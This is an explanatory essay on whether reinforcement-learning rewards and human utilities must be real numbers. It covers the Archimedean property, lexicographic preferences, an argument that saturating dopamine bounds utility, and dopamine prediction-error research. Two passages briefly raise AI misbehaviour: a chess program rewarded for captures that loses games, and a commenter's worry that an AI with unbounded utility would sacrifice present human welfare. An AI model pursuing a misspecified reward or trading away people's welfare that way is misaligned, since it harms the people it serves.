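# Must reward be a real number? Finite brains and infinite value

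## Reward, utility and the Archimedean property

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that it receives after each action. Neuroscientists and psychologists describe animals and people in much the same way. In nearly all of this work the reward is a real number, the ordinary kind that marks a point on a line. Two arguments depend on that choice. The first is that the brain's reward signals have a maximum, so people cannot value anything without limit. The second is that some tasks have a structure of value that real numbers cannot express, so an agent that learns from real-valued rewards will probably never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to take on roughly any intellectual task that a person can.

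Much of the disagreement in this debate comes from mixing up the terms "reward", "value" and "utility".

### Four things with similar names

A reward signal is a quantity, received from outside or generated internally, that strengthens or weakens a learner's behaviour. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a robot that gathers empty soda cans in an office gets +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. In other tasks, such as running a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the learner may observe a list of sensor readings and set a temperature and a stirring rate at once, but the reward is always a single number.

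The return is the sum of rewards over time. If a task has no natural end, that sum can be infinite, as it is for an agent that gets +1 at every step forever. Theorists therefore usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. The endless stream of +1s then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A utility function summarises an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices among gambles meet four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. The numbers come from the choices, and the theorem does not require any quantity inside the agent to match them. Even the scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding seven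 would not change the agent's choices. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns against taking this kind of utility, which describes decisions, for a measure of well-being.

What a person cares about is distinct from reward, return and utility. When a parent buys life insurance, signing the form may bring brief relief, which is a reward signal. That relief and any satisfactions that follow make up a return. The parent's willingness to pay this premium but not one twice as high is a fact about choice, which a utility function can record. But the parent cares about the children keeping their home after the parent has died and can no longer receive any reward signal.

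The reward an engineer specifies can also fail to match the engineer's goal. Sutton and Barto warn that a designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces may get a program that captures pieces but loses the game. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) accordingly distinguishes the case where the preferences belong to the agent itself from the case where they belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. The hypothesis, due to Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

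### Adding up small amounts

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any positive number r, however small, and any number y, some whole number n makes n × r larger than y. For example, 501 copies of 0.01 add up to more than 5. Exceeding a trillion takes far more copies, but still a finite number.

The property is named after Archimedes, who used something close to it as an axiom. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, points out that Archimedes deliberately restricted the axiom to lines, surfaces and solids. It is hard to deny for those, but it is much less obvious that value behaves like length. Alexander's example is a disagreement among the early utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham wanted to give each pleasure a number, so that moral dilemmas could be settled by calculation. John Stuart Mill replied that people who know two pleasures well sometimes rank one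 so far above the other that they would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure". If Mill was right, value is non-Archimedean, because no quantity of some goods adds up to certain other goods.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite value

Non-Archimedean value differs from very large value, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose somebody values years of life, and let n be the number of years.

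If n years are worth n/(n + 1), every extra year adds value, but the total never reaches 1. One year is worth 0.5, nine years 0.9 and ninety-nine years 0.99. So a bound on value does not make a person indifferent to extra years beyond some point, although later years add very little.

If n years of life are worth n, value is unbounded, because it eventually exceeds any finite number. Every finite lifespan still has finite value, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one. This kind of unbounded value is also Archimedean, since enough extra weeks outweigh any fixed number of years.

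A single outcome has infinite value if it is worth more than every real number. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 for every step that the pole stays up. Without discounting, balancing it forever has an infinite return. With this plain kind of infinity, an agent that earned +2 per step forever would have the same return, so the return no longer favours +2 over +1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an infinite return also has the same expected value as a certainty of it.

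### Lives first, then money

Value can be non-Archimedean without any infinite quantity. Suppose each outcome is a pair of numbers, lives saved and dollars gained, and outcomes are ranked by lives, with dollars used only to break ties. This is called lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. The pair (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (2, 5) beats (2, 3). No sum of money outweighs one more life saved, so the Archimedean property fails even though both numbers in every pair are finite.

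The obvious way to try to do the same job with a single number is to put a price on each life. If an outcome's score is ten million times the number of lives plus the number of dollars, the ranking is right for smaller sums but wrongly puts $10,000,001 above one life. Any other price fails in the same way at a different sum.

A better score adds m/(m + 1) for m dollars to the number of lives saved. Any amount of money then counts for less than one life, so the score ranks every certain outcome correctly as long as lives come in whole numbers. But it can rank gambles incorrectly. Someone who puts lives strictly first prefers a 1% chance of saving one life to a certain million dollars, because an expected 0.01 lives is more than none. The score reverses this preference, giving 0.01 to the chance and almost 1 to the money.

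When the first entry can be any real number (a probability of survival, say), no real-valued score can represent the lexicographic ordering of the plane, even when outcomes are certain. Such a score would have to give each value of the first entry its own interval of the number line, to hold the different amounts of money that can go with it. These intervals cannot overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be an interval for every value. Rizza (2015) starts from this fact and shows that utilities drawn from larger number systems, which contain the real numbers, can represent the ordering.

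The entries in a pair need not be large, either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a planner whose value is a pair, with the probability of staying safe first and the expected total reward second. From one position, the planner gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, where both directions are equally safe, it goes right for the reward. A probability never exceeds 1, so if the reward is also capped, every number in the problem is bounded, but the value is still non-Archimedean.

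### The continuity axiom

Three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions allow pairs like these. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). And if it prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion (independence).

The fourth axiom, continuity, says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse. Bowling and colleagues instead require a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and getting A with probability p and C otherwise. Given the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent.

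Now try it on lives and money. Let A be one life saved and no money, B a single dollar, and C nothing:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1)
- C = (0, 0)

A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise saves p lives on average, while B saves none. The gamble is therefore better than B whenever p is above zero, even at one in a trillion. At p = 0 the gamble is just C, which is worse than B. No value of p makes the gamble and B equally good, so continuity fails. Shakerinava and colleagues produce the same failure with an "infinitely bad" outcome, one so unsafe that any probability of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

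The LessWrong essay gives an example against calling an agent irrational for violating continuity. Suppose someone prefers green socks to red ones and would also like to live forever. Under continuity, this person must be willing to give up some tiny chance of immortality for green socks, and the essay's author does not think rationality requires that. The author still thinks an agent loses little in practice by satisfying the axiom. An agent that ranks immortality strictly first can consider sock colour only when it cannot tell which choice makes immortality more likely, and in most situations it would do better to keep thinking about immortality. This is a problem for lexicographic preferences as a description of ordinary people, because someone who put lives first in every choice would hardly ever consider money.

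Continuity is the axiom that makes a single number enough. Melvin Hausner (1954) dropped it, kept the other three, and showed that expected utility still works if each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one and the agent compares the expected lists lexicographically. Two entries are enough for lives and money, but restatements of his theorem differ on how long the list can be. Shakerinava and colleagues state it with a finite list, whereas Nakamura describes Hausner's axioms as yielding an infinite-dimensional utility.

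In reinforcement learning, Bowling and colleagues prove that a real-valued reward that depends only on the agent's latest step can capture a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. The fifth governs how an intervening step scales the strength of a preference. The reward hypothesis, at least in the form they give it, therefore does not hold for goals that violate continuity.

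### Infinite objects with finite value

Something that involves infinity can still have a finite value. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and an examiner might give ten marks for the proof. Similarly, the endless stream of +1s has infinitely many terms but a discounted value of 10.

The size of a thing doesn't determine the size of its value. The death of one patient is a finite event, but a designer may still want to score it at minus infinity. Conversely, a person can think about an infinite set without valuing anything infinitely, and a reward for a theorem about that set can be as small as any other.

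### The two arguments

The two arguments are more at odds than their shared theme suggests. If people have only bounded rewards and are still generally intelligent, it is harder to believe that an agent needs rewards richer than the real numbers to reach general intelligence.

The argument from saturating brain signals has three premises:

1. The brain represents how much a person values things by means of physical reward signals, such as the concentration of dopamine and the firing rates of neurons.
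2. These signals saturate. Each has a maximum that it cannot exceed.
3. If the signal that represents value has a maximum, then so does the value that it represents.
4. Therefore a person's utility function is bounded, and nobody can value anything without limit.

The premises are about reward signals, but the conclusion is about utility and what people care about, so the argument depends on premise 3 to connect them.

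The argument from non-Archimedean tasks is Alexander's. One of his illustrations is a robotic surgeon for which each of a series of blunders is significantly worse than the one before, and killing the patient is significantly worse than all of them. For readers who doubt that medicine really works like this, he offers a task in which the agent writes mathematical theories and earns applause according to their logical strength. His reasoning comes to this:

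1. Some tasks have rewards with a non-Archimedean structure.
2. Real numbers cannot accurately measure a non-Archimedean structure, as Alexander proves for a precise sense of "accurately measure".
3. Traditional reinforcement learning uses only real-valued rewards, so on these tasks its rewards will mislead the agent.
4. An AGI should have no trouble at least understanding and attempting such tasks, whether or not it does them well.
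5. Therefore traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI.

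## The argument that saturating brain signals limit what people can value

The argument from saturating signals comes from a long exchange among commenters under an online essay that opposed valuing future people less than present ones. Their practical worry was artificial intelligence. One argued that a designer whose utility function is unbounded should never build an AI with a bounded one, because that trades unlimited potential for a limited amount. Another worried that if people's utility functions are bounded and the AI's is not, the AI will sacrifice any amount of present human welfare to create a good enough future for people who don't exist yet.

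A third commenter thought all this was hypothetical, because human utility is surely bounded. The commenter reasoned that the brain compares possible futures, so it must represent their utility somehow. The obvious candidates are the firing rates of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals such as dopamine and endorphins (the body's own opioids), and none of these can rise without limit. Pain may seem proportional to the number of lashes at first, but not if the whipping continues. The commenter guessed that a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values, would represent human utility pretty well. People's tendency to react about equally to very different numbers of victims also seemed to support a bound.

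An opponent summarised this argument as "dopamine is bounded, so utility is bounded". The sceptic rightly objected that there was more to it, having also argued that a brain of about 1,300 cubic centimetres is too small to represent unbounded quantities by any means. This second argument is harder to answer, because a brain whose dopamine saturates could track value in some other way, but any other way would still be limited by the brain's size.

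### A utility function is not a chemical

Several commenters replied that the sceptic had mistaken a model of someone's choices for a part of the brain. A person's utility function need not be stored inside the person, just as the equation for a thrown ball's path isn't stored inside the ball. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an essay from the same community, goes further. It grants that an extremely complex utility function could in principle model a human's preferences, but points out that infinitely many other methods would also work, so we should ask which model is most useful.

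The sceptic fairly answered that some mechanism in a finite brain still makes the decision. But a mechanism can compare two things without having a signal as large as either of them. For example, the beam of a two-pan balance can tilt only until it hits a stop, and it tilts just as far for 10 kilograms against 20 as for 1 against 2. The balance correctly shows which load is heavier in both cases, though somebody who looked only at the beam's angle would conclude that it can't register anything heavier than the load that first pushes it to the stop.

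One commenter described his own feelings in much the same terms, using the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. He wrote that he might feel equally bad about the torture of Busy Beaver(10) people and of Busy Beaver(1000) people, but would still prefer the smaller number if he had to choose.

This refutes premise 3, the step from a maximum signal to a maximum value, but it does not show that anyone's utility is unbounded. A balance will break under a heavy enough load, and someone with a bounded utility function can still prefer less torture. If an unbounded utility u starts at zero, then u/(1 + u) ranks every outcome in the same order but stays below 1, like the n/(n + 1) score for years of life. The two functions differ only in how they rank gambles, so choices between certain outcomes cannot show whether utility is bounded.

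### Small steps that add up

Another commenter suggested that a limited signal could represent something unlimited, because dopamine might mark changes in utility. Dopamine would rise for a while when someone moves to a better state, then return to its usual level, and it would fall temporarily after a move to a worse state. The commenter thought something similar happens with happiness, which tends to return to a default after good or bad luck. A man who becomes rich and ends up no happier than before has not necessarily wasted his effort, because his utility may have stayed higher even though his happiness returned to normal.

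In symbols, let each change in utility be a number d between −1 and 1, and let the level of utility after t changes be

U = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_t.

No single change exceeds 1, but a thousand changes of +1 bring the level to 1,000 and a million bring it to 1,000,000. Whatever limit someone proposes, enough steps will pass it. (The steps mustn't shrink too fast. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1.)

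So the level is unbounded, but it is never infinite, because after t steps it is at most t, and t is always finite. Mathematicians can assign values to endless sums. *Evaluating the Infinite*, for example, uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite ones, to give such sums fine-grained infinite values. But a brain that takes one step after another never reaches the end of an endless sum. The case for unbounded utility therefore doesn't depend on brains using something like surreal numbers to represent infinite utilities, just as counting doesn't depend on representing infinite numbers. The sceptic missed the difference between unbounded and infinite when he claimed that it does.

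The proposal has two problems as an account of real brains. The first is that a capped signal will understate a big jump. If someone's situation improves by 1,000 units all at once, the signal can register only 1, but it would register all 1,000 if the improvement came in steps of 1 unit. The running total would then depend on how gradually the improvement came as well as on its size.

The other problem is that if dopamine returns to normal after each change, something else must store the total, and that store has a limited capacity. Suppose, generously, that a brain registers ten full-sized steps every second for 80 years. The total could then never exceed about 25 billion, which a 35-bit counter could hold. So utility on this model still has a ceiling in an actual lifetime, but the ceiling comes from the length of the life, not from the maximum level of dopamine.

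The commenter offered the mechanism as a hypothetical, and recordings of dopamine neurons provide evidence about how close it is to the truth. But even a hypothetical mechanism is a counterexample to premise 3, because that premise is supposed to hold for any signal that represents value.

### One rule for endlessly many cases

The commenter who gave the Busy Beaver example also pointed out that he could state a preference about infinitely many cases in one finite sentence. He prefers i people being tortured to j people being tortured whenever i is less than j and everything else is the same. He did not need a separate feeling or table entry for each pair of numbers. Others made the same point with the function f(x) = 3x, which has no upper limit but is easy to understand, and with the Peano axioms, a finite set of rules that describes all the whole numbers.

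The sceptic replied that a brain can't take in numbers beyond a certain size in one lifetime. He was right about numbers written out in full. Someone who read three digits a second for 80 years without sleeping would read about 7.6 billion digits, and most whole numbers are longer than that. Some gigantic numbers have names short enough to take in, such as "Busy Beaver(1000)", but a person can hear only a limited number of names in a lifetime.

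It is less clear why this should matter. Someone who knows how to add knows a procedure that applies even to numbers nobody will ever write down, and a rule for ranking outcomes can be general in the same way. The sceptic's better question was how this bears on human utility, since a person can understand an unbounded function without having preferences that follow one. For example, someone can understand 3x perfectly well and still hardly care whether a disaster kills one billion people or three billion.

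### n deaths or 2n deaths

The commenters then tried to settle the matter with an example in which an all-knowing being called Omega will kill either n or 2n people, and you must choose which. Omega tells you that n is a whole number far too large to define within your lifetime. You would presumably still choose n.

As the commenter who proposed the case admitted, this doesn't prove that utility is unbounded, since a bounded function can also rank n deaths above 2n every time. He therefore changed the choice to a gamble:

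- n people die for certain, or
- 2n people die with probability 99.999%, and nobody dies with probability 0.001%.

Suppose you always prefer the first option, whatever n is. Let D(n) be the disutility of n deaths, meaning how bad they are, with D(0) = 0. If you maximise expected utility, then D(n) must be less than 0.99999 × D(2n). Rearranged, this gives

D(2n) > D(n)/0.99999 ≈ 1.00001 × D(n).

Each time the number of deaths doubles, the disutility must therefore grow by a factor of at least 1/0.99999. After k doublings it has grown by a factor of at least (1/0.99999)^k, which eventually exceeds any limit. If D is bounded, your preference must reverse at some number of deaths. For example, if D(n) = n/(n + 1), you would prefer n certain deaths when n is below 49,999, be indifferent at 49,999, and choose the gamble above it.

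The proof is correct, but the growth it demands is extremely slow. The table gives the minimum disutility, counting one death as 1.

| Doublings | Number of deaths | Disutility must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 1.0003 |
| 266 | about 10^80 | 1.0027 |
| 69,315 | a number with 20,866 digits | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits | about 22,000 |

Disutility doesn't have to double until the number of people has doubled about 69,315 times. Up to 10^80 people, far more than have ever lived, the required increase is less than 0.3%. The sceptic's complaint that you can't extrapolate to infinity from a few samples near zero has some force here. His opponents replied that the argument was a proof by induction, not an extrapolation, and they were right about the logic. But the proof assumes a preference that holds for every n, and no one has tested that preference on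 a number with 20,866 digits.

The argument also assumes that people maximize expected utility. Someone who ignores any chance as small as 0.001% treats a 99.999% chance of 2n deaths as certain, so they will always choose n deaths, even with a bounded utility function. This violates the axioms of expected utility theory, but it is not an outlandish way to decide.

Always choosing n deaths also has a troubling consequence when you chain the choices together. You prefer one certain death to a 99.999% chance of two deaths. By the independence axiom, you must also prefer that 99.999% chance of two deaths to a roughly 99.998% chance of four. Each further step doubles the deaths and multiplies their probability by 99.999%. After a million steps, you must prefer one certain death to roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of 2^1,000,000 deaths. The chain never stops, so for any probability, however tiny, you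 must let one person die for certain to avoid that probability of some sufficiently enormous disaster.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call attitudes of this sort "reckless" and the alternative "timid". Reckless views run into trouble with infinite and unbounded payoffs. Timid views tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and they can make what you ought to do depend on events in remote parts of space and time that you can't influence. For example, if D is bounded so that each extra death adds less when the total is already high, the badness of a death here can depend on how many people have died in a distant galaxy. Since both attitudes have strange results, the oddness of preferring the gamble for some huge n doesn't by itself show that human utility is unbounded.

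### What sixteen bits can do

The sceptic claimed that a brain could make choices like Omega's with only a few bits of utility, on the principle that lots of death is bad and less death is not so bad. A crude table shows that this is nearly right. In it, zero deaths score 0, one death scores 1, two or three deaths score 2, four to seven score 3, and so on, with one more unit for every doubling. For any n from 1 to 10^80, the score for 2n is one unit higher than the score for n. Since no score exceeds 267, this raises the score by at least 0.3%, far more than the 0.001% that the example requires. Nine bits are enough to store any of these scores.

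But this one test is easy to pass, and the same table gives terrible results in other cases. It scores 10^80 deaths as only 266 times worse than one, so an agent using it would accept a 1 in 300 chance of killing 10^80 people to save one person from certain death.

With all 16 bits, the table can be much better. One code stands for zero deaths, and each of the others stands for a disutility about 0.28% greater than the one before, so the table covers disutilities from 1 to 10^80. It can represent the preferences of someone who thinks that n deaths are exactly n times as bad as one, with an error of less than 0.3%. Except when two options are almost equally bad, an agent with this table would make the same choices as that person, including choices between gambles, about any number of deaths up to 10^80.

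This shows that the sceptic's guess about the number of bits was right, but it undermines the argument from saturation. The highest code is the last of 65,536 physical states, and it can represent a disutility of 267 or of 10^80, depending on how the agent uses it to make choices. A signal's maximum therefore limits how many values the agent can tell apart, but not how large those values are. Someone who knew the maximum concentration of dopamine would still not know whether it represented a good lunch or saving the world.

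The sceptic was wrong, however, to think that sixteen bits would suffice even when the numbers of people took 256 bits to write down. There are 2^256 such numbers and only 2^16 codes, so on average 2^240 death tolls must share each code. An agent that relied on the table alone would often be indifferent between 1,000 deaths and 1,001. Giving every toll up to 10^80 its own code takes 266 bits, which is only about 33 bytes. Or the agent can skip the codes and compare the two tolls digit by digit, as people do with long numbers.

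### Finitely many states

The sceptic's broader point, that no brain contains an unbounded scale of value, is right in a literal sense. A brain is small and noisy, so it has only finitely many states that it can reliably tell apart. If it stores utilities at all, it can store only finitely many different ones at a time, and one of them must be the largest.

Yet the same reasoning applies to the bounded alternative. There are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1, and a brain with finitely many states can't have a separate state for each of them, any more than it can for each whole number. Nor can it contain an infinite amount of anything, although one of its states might stand for an infinite value, just as a few ink marks can stand for π. Both "human utility is a real number between 0 and 1" and "human utility has no upper limit" are therefore idealisations, and the finite size of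 the brain can't be a reason to reject one and accept the other.

People often make this kind of choice about finite machines. Computer scientists describe laptops as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, even though, as the sceptic pointed out, a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and real things are finite. They use the model because it captures what the programs do, and they treat running out of memory as a separate fact about the hardware. Similarly, it is natural to say that a pocket calculator adds, even though it can't add numbers that don't fit on its display. A list of the calculator's finite states is the better description for someone who wants to know when the display will overflow.

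For utility, the evidence may not show whether the function is bounded or unbounded. The bounded function n/(n + 10^80) never reaches 1, but it makes n certain deaths preferable to the gamble for every n up to about 5 × 10^84. For death tolls in the billions, it is so close to proportional to n that no experiment could detect the difference. A person with this utility function would behave identically to a person with an unbounded one in every choice either could ever face.

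The better idealisation therefore depends on what it describes. A bounded scale suits feelings, which seem to level off, as the lashes example suggests. For a principle such as "never double the number of deaths for a 0.001% chance of avoiding them", the unbounded description is simpler because it needs no arbitrary cut-off at some enormous n. Occam's razor, which the sceptic used to argue for simple finite utilities, favours the unbounded description in this case.

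People who favour bounded utility can also defend it without appealing to brain chemistry. *The Limits of Human Joy and Sorrow*, a blog post by an economist, assumes that people are rational and argues that their joy and suffering must be bounded because of the bets they would refuse. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* is by a writer who thinks of himself as having a bounded utility function because unbounded ones lead to paradoxes, though he admits that he has no fully satisfying argument.

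## What is known about the brain's reward signals

Recordings from single neurons suggest that a burst of dopamine activity marks how much better things have turned out than the animal predicted. When an animal gets something good that it fully expected, the neurons do not react. The argument from saturation is based on a different assumption, that dopamine rises with how much a person values something.

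### The reward prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used a learning rule from computer science to explain recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate at the moment when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light.

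The rule is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps a prediction V of the total reward still to come. At each moment it computes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is the discount factor. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive if things are going better than predicted, zero if they are going as predicted, and negative if they are going worse. The learner then corrects V(now) by adding a fraction of δ to it.

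In this example, the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the learner adds half of each error to its prediction. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction before the light stays at 0. The first trial raises its prediction after the light to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. When the juice comes, nothing more will follow, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding half of that raises the prediction after the light to 0.75.

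| Trial | Prediction after the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The errors move from the juice to the light, as the bursts did in the monkeys, and the −1 in the last row corresponds to the dip in firing.

In every row, the two errors add up to the juice the monkey got, because each prediction is added once and subtracted once. The commenter who suggested that dopamine might mark changes in utility, with something else keeping the total, was therefore fairly close to the standard theory. A brain could recover the total reward by adding up its prediction errors, although these recordings don't show that any brain does so.

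Neuroscientists still argue about whether temporal-difference learning accurately describes what dopamine does when animals learn. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when experimenters stimulated a group of neurons that feed into the dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in this input. Under a long, steady train of pulses, their response settled below zero, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. Temporal-difference learning predicts this, because if the prediction stays at V and no reward arrives, the prediction error is δ = γV − V = −(1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.9, that is −1 when V is 10 and −2 when V is 20. So the circuit can compute something very like a prediction error, but the experiment doesn't show how much of an animal's learning depends on it.

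### Error, prediction and reward

The brain's "reward signal" can mean the reward r, the prediction V or the error δ. Dopamine bursts fit δ best. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, r reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain, so dopamine recordings don't show directly how the brain sets r or whether r has a maximum. A small δ also doesn't mean that something has little value. Someone whose usual salary arrives on the usual day has a prediction error of about zero, but would care a great deal if the salary stopped.

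There is good evidence that prediction errors can drive learning. *Heads for learning, tails for memory* describes experiments in which switching on the dopamine system with light while an animal perceived a stimulus could make the animal associate that stimulus with reward. A rival view, called incentive salience, is that dopamine controls how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. *Putting desire on a budget* tries to fit both roles into temporal-difference learning. On either view, the learned value is distinct from the burst of dopamine.

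Dopamine carries information about how much an animal wants something. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for rewards of different sizes. Their bids for the same reward varied from trial to trial, and the firing of their dopamine neurons varied with the bids. This gives some support to the first premise of the saturation argument, that physical signals represent how much a person values things. But a burst of firing reflects how far a value is from what the animal predicted, and you can't work out the value from that difference alone.

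### How far the firing can go

Every neuron has a maximum firing rate. *Deficits in context-dependent adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* mentions that the brain can partly get around this limit by recruiting more neurons as the reward grows. But a brain has a finite number of neurons, so the total signal also has a physical maximum.

Experiments with ordinary rewards don't show where that maximum is. *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, 2005) reports recordings from two macaques that had learned how much juice to expect from various pictures. In one monkey, the typical response to a picture rose from about 3 spikes per second when no juice was due to about 6 when the average amount due was 0.25 ml. The experimenters also gave juice without warning, in drops of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.50 ml. Larger drops produced larger responses, and the largest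 raised the median firing rate by 159%.

Results from mice are similar. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, dopamine release grew as water rewards increased from 0.3 to 10 microlitres in all four brain regions measured, though more weakly in the prefrontal cortex. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* fits a logarithmic curve to the responses of five mice to seven volumes of water. On such a curve, each doubling of an already large reward adds about the same amount to the response. The curve gets flatter but never stops rising, so the flattening isn't evidence of a maximum. However, a curve that levels off at much larger volumes could also fit the same seven points.

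The minimum firing rate is easier to find, since a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times per second. Dopamine neurons normally fire slowly, so their rate can fall much less after a disappointment than it can rise after a pleasant surprise. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, notes that researchers must consider the full length of the dip in firing to measure a disappointment properly. Even when the rate can't fall any further, a longer pause may therefore still signal a greater disappointment.

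A cap on the error would not cap the learned value at the same level, because capped steps can add up, as in the commenter's model of utility. If δ can never exceed 1 and a learner adds half of each error to its prediction, a reward worth 1,000 on every trial still raises the prediction to close to 1,000, but slowly, by 0.5 per trial.

Rare rewards are a bigger problem. Suppose the reward is 1,000 on 1% of trials and nothing on the rest, and prediction errors are limited to between −1 and 1. If the animal predicts a small value V, the error is 1 on a rewarded trial and −V on an unrewarded one. The prediction settles where these balance on average, at 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 × V. That makes V about 0.01, a thousand times lower than the true average of 10 per trial. A saturating error signal would therefore distort how an animal values rare, large rewards, even though it sets no fixed limit on the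 values the animal can learn.

### Rescaling to the rewards on offer

Tobler and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also adjust their sensitivity. They showed a monkey three pictures in an unpredictable order. Each meant a 50% chance of juice two seconds later, but the amount was 0.05 ml for one picture, 0.15 ml for another and 0.50 ml for the third. When the juice came, the 57 neurons they recorded gave nearly the same response to all three amounts, despite the tenfold difference. The neurons responded more strongly in other conditions, so they had not reached their maximum.

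Schultz later described the response as the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the rewards that the animal expects. The arithmetic works out neatly for the three pictures:

| Possible amounts (ml) | Average | Standard deviation | Error when juice comes | Error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0 or 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
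| 0 or 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The same amount of juice could produce opposite responses. In the other monkey, 0.15 ml raised firing when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the alternative was 0.50 ml. This held for the 53 neurons as a group, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of them individually.

The neurons therefore have no fixed ratio of spikes to juice. They work like a voltmeter with a range switch, where a needle at the end of the dial can mean 1 volt or 100 volts, depending on the switch's setting. The highest voltage the meter can measure depends on its highest setting, not on the length of the dial. Tobler and colleagues tested a tenfold range of rewards, so their experiment doesn't show how much further the neurons can adjust.

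Rescaling also makes it harder to keep a running total of utility. Ten surprises of 0.025 ml of juice and ten of 0.25 ml would produce the same bursts, so a brain that added up the bursts would give them the same total. To tell them apart, it would have to multiply each burst by the current scale before adding. Information about the scale was available in this experiment, because the neurons responded more strongly to the pictures that promised more juice on average.

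Some neurons elsewhere in the brain adjust similarly. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports that some cells in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes, respond less to a reward if the previous trial was also rewarding. Only about 15% of the cells did this, so others there may respond more consistently to the same reward.

### More than one number

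Schultz, Dayan and Montague thought that dopamine neurons broadcast a single number. The neurons responded similarly to one another, and their bursts did not differ between a piece of apple and a drop of juice. But the three also argued that a single number isn't enough for realistic behaviour. An animal that knows only that things went better than expected, not which kind of reward it got, may learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

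Later work found that some dopamine neurons react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, while others do the reverse. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that the brain predicts a range of possible rewards and their probabilities, instead of only the average reward. If each kind of neuron trains its own prediction, the predictions spread across that range.

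If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a prediction that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles at 5. One that gives good surprises nine times the weight settles at 9, where the weighted surprises balance because 9 × (10 − 9) = 1 × (9 − 0). One with the opposite weights settles at 1. A reward of 5 is therefore worse than the optimistic prediction and better than the pessimistic one. Dabney and colleagues saw this pattern in recordings from mice. In one mouse, the same 5-microlitre reward made some dopamine neurons fire above their usual rate and others below it. The more optimistic neurons also tended to react more strongly to good surprises. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex in primates.

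Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount the future. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice on four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They recorded 50 dopamine neurons and estimated each neuron's discount factor from how its response to the odours fell as the delay grew. The discount factors varied widely, and a neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second task, which suggests that the discount factor is a lasting property of the cell.

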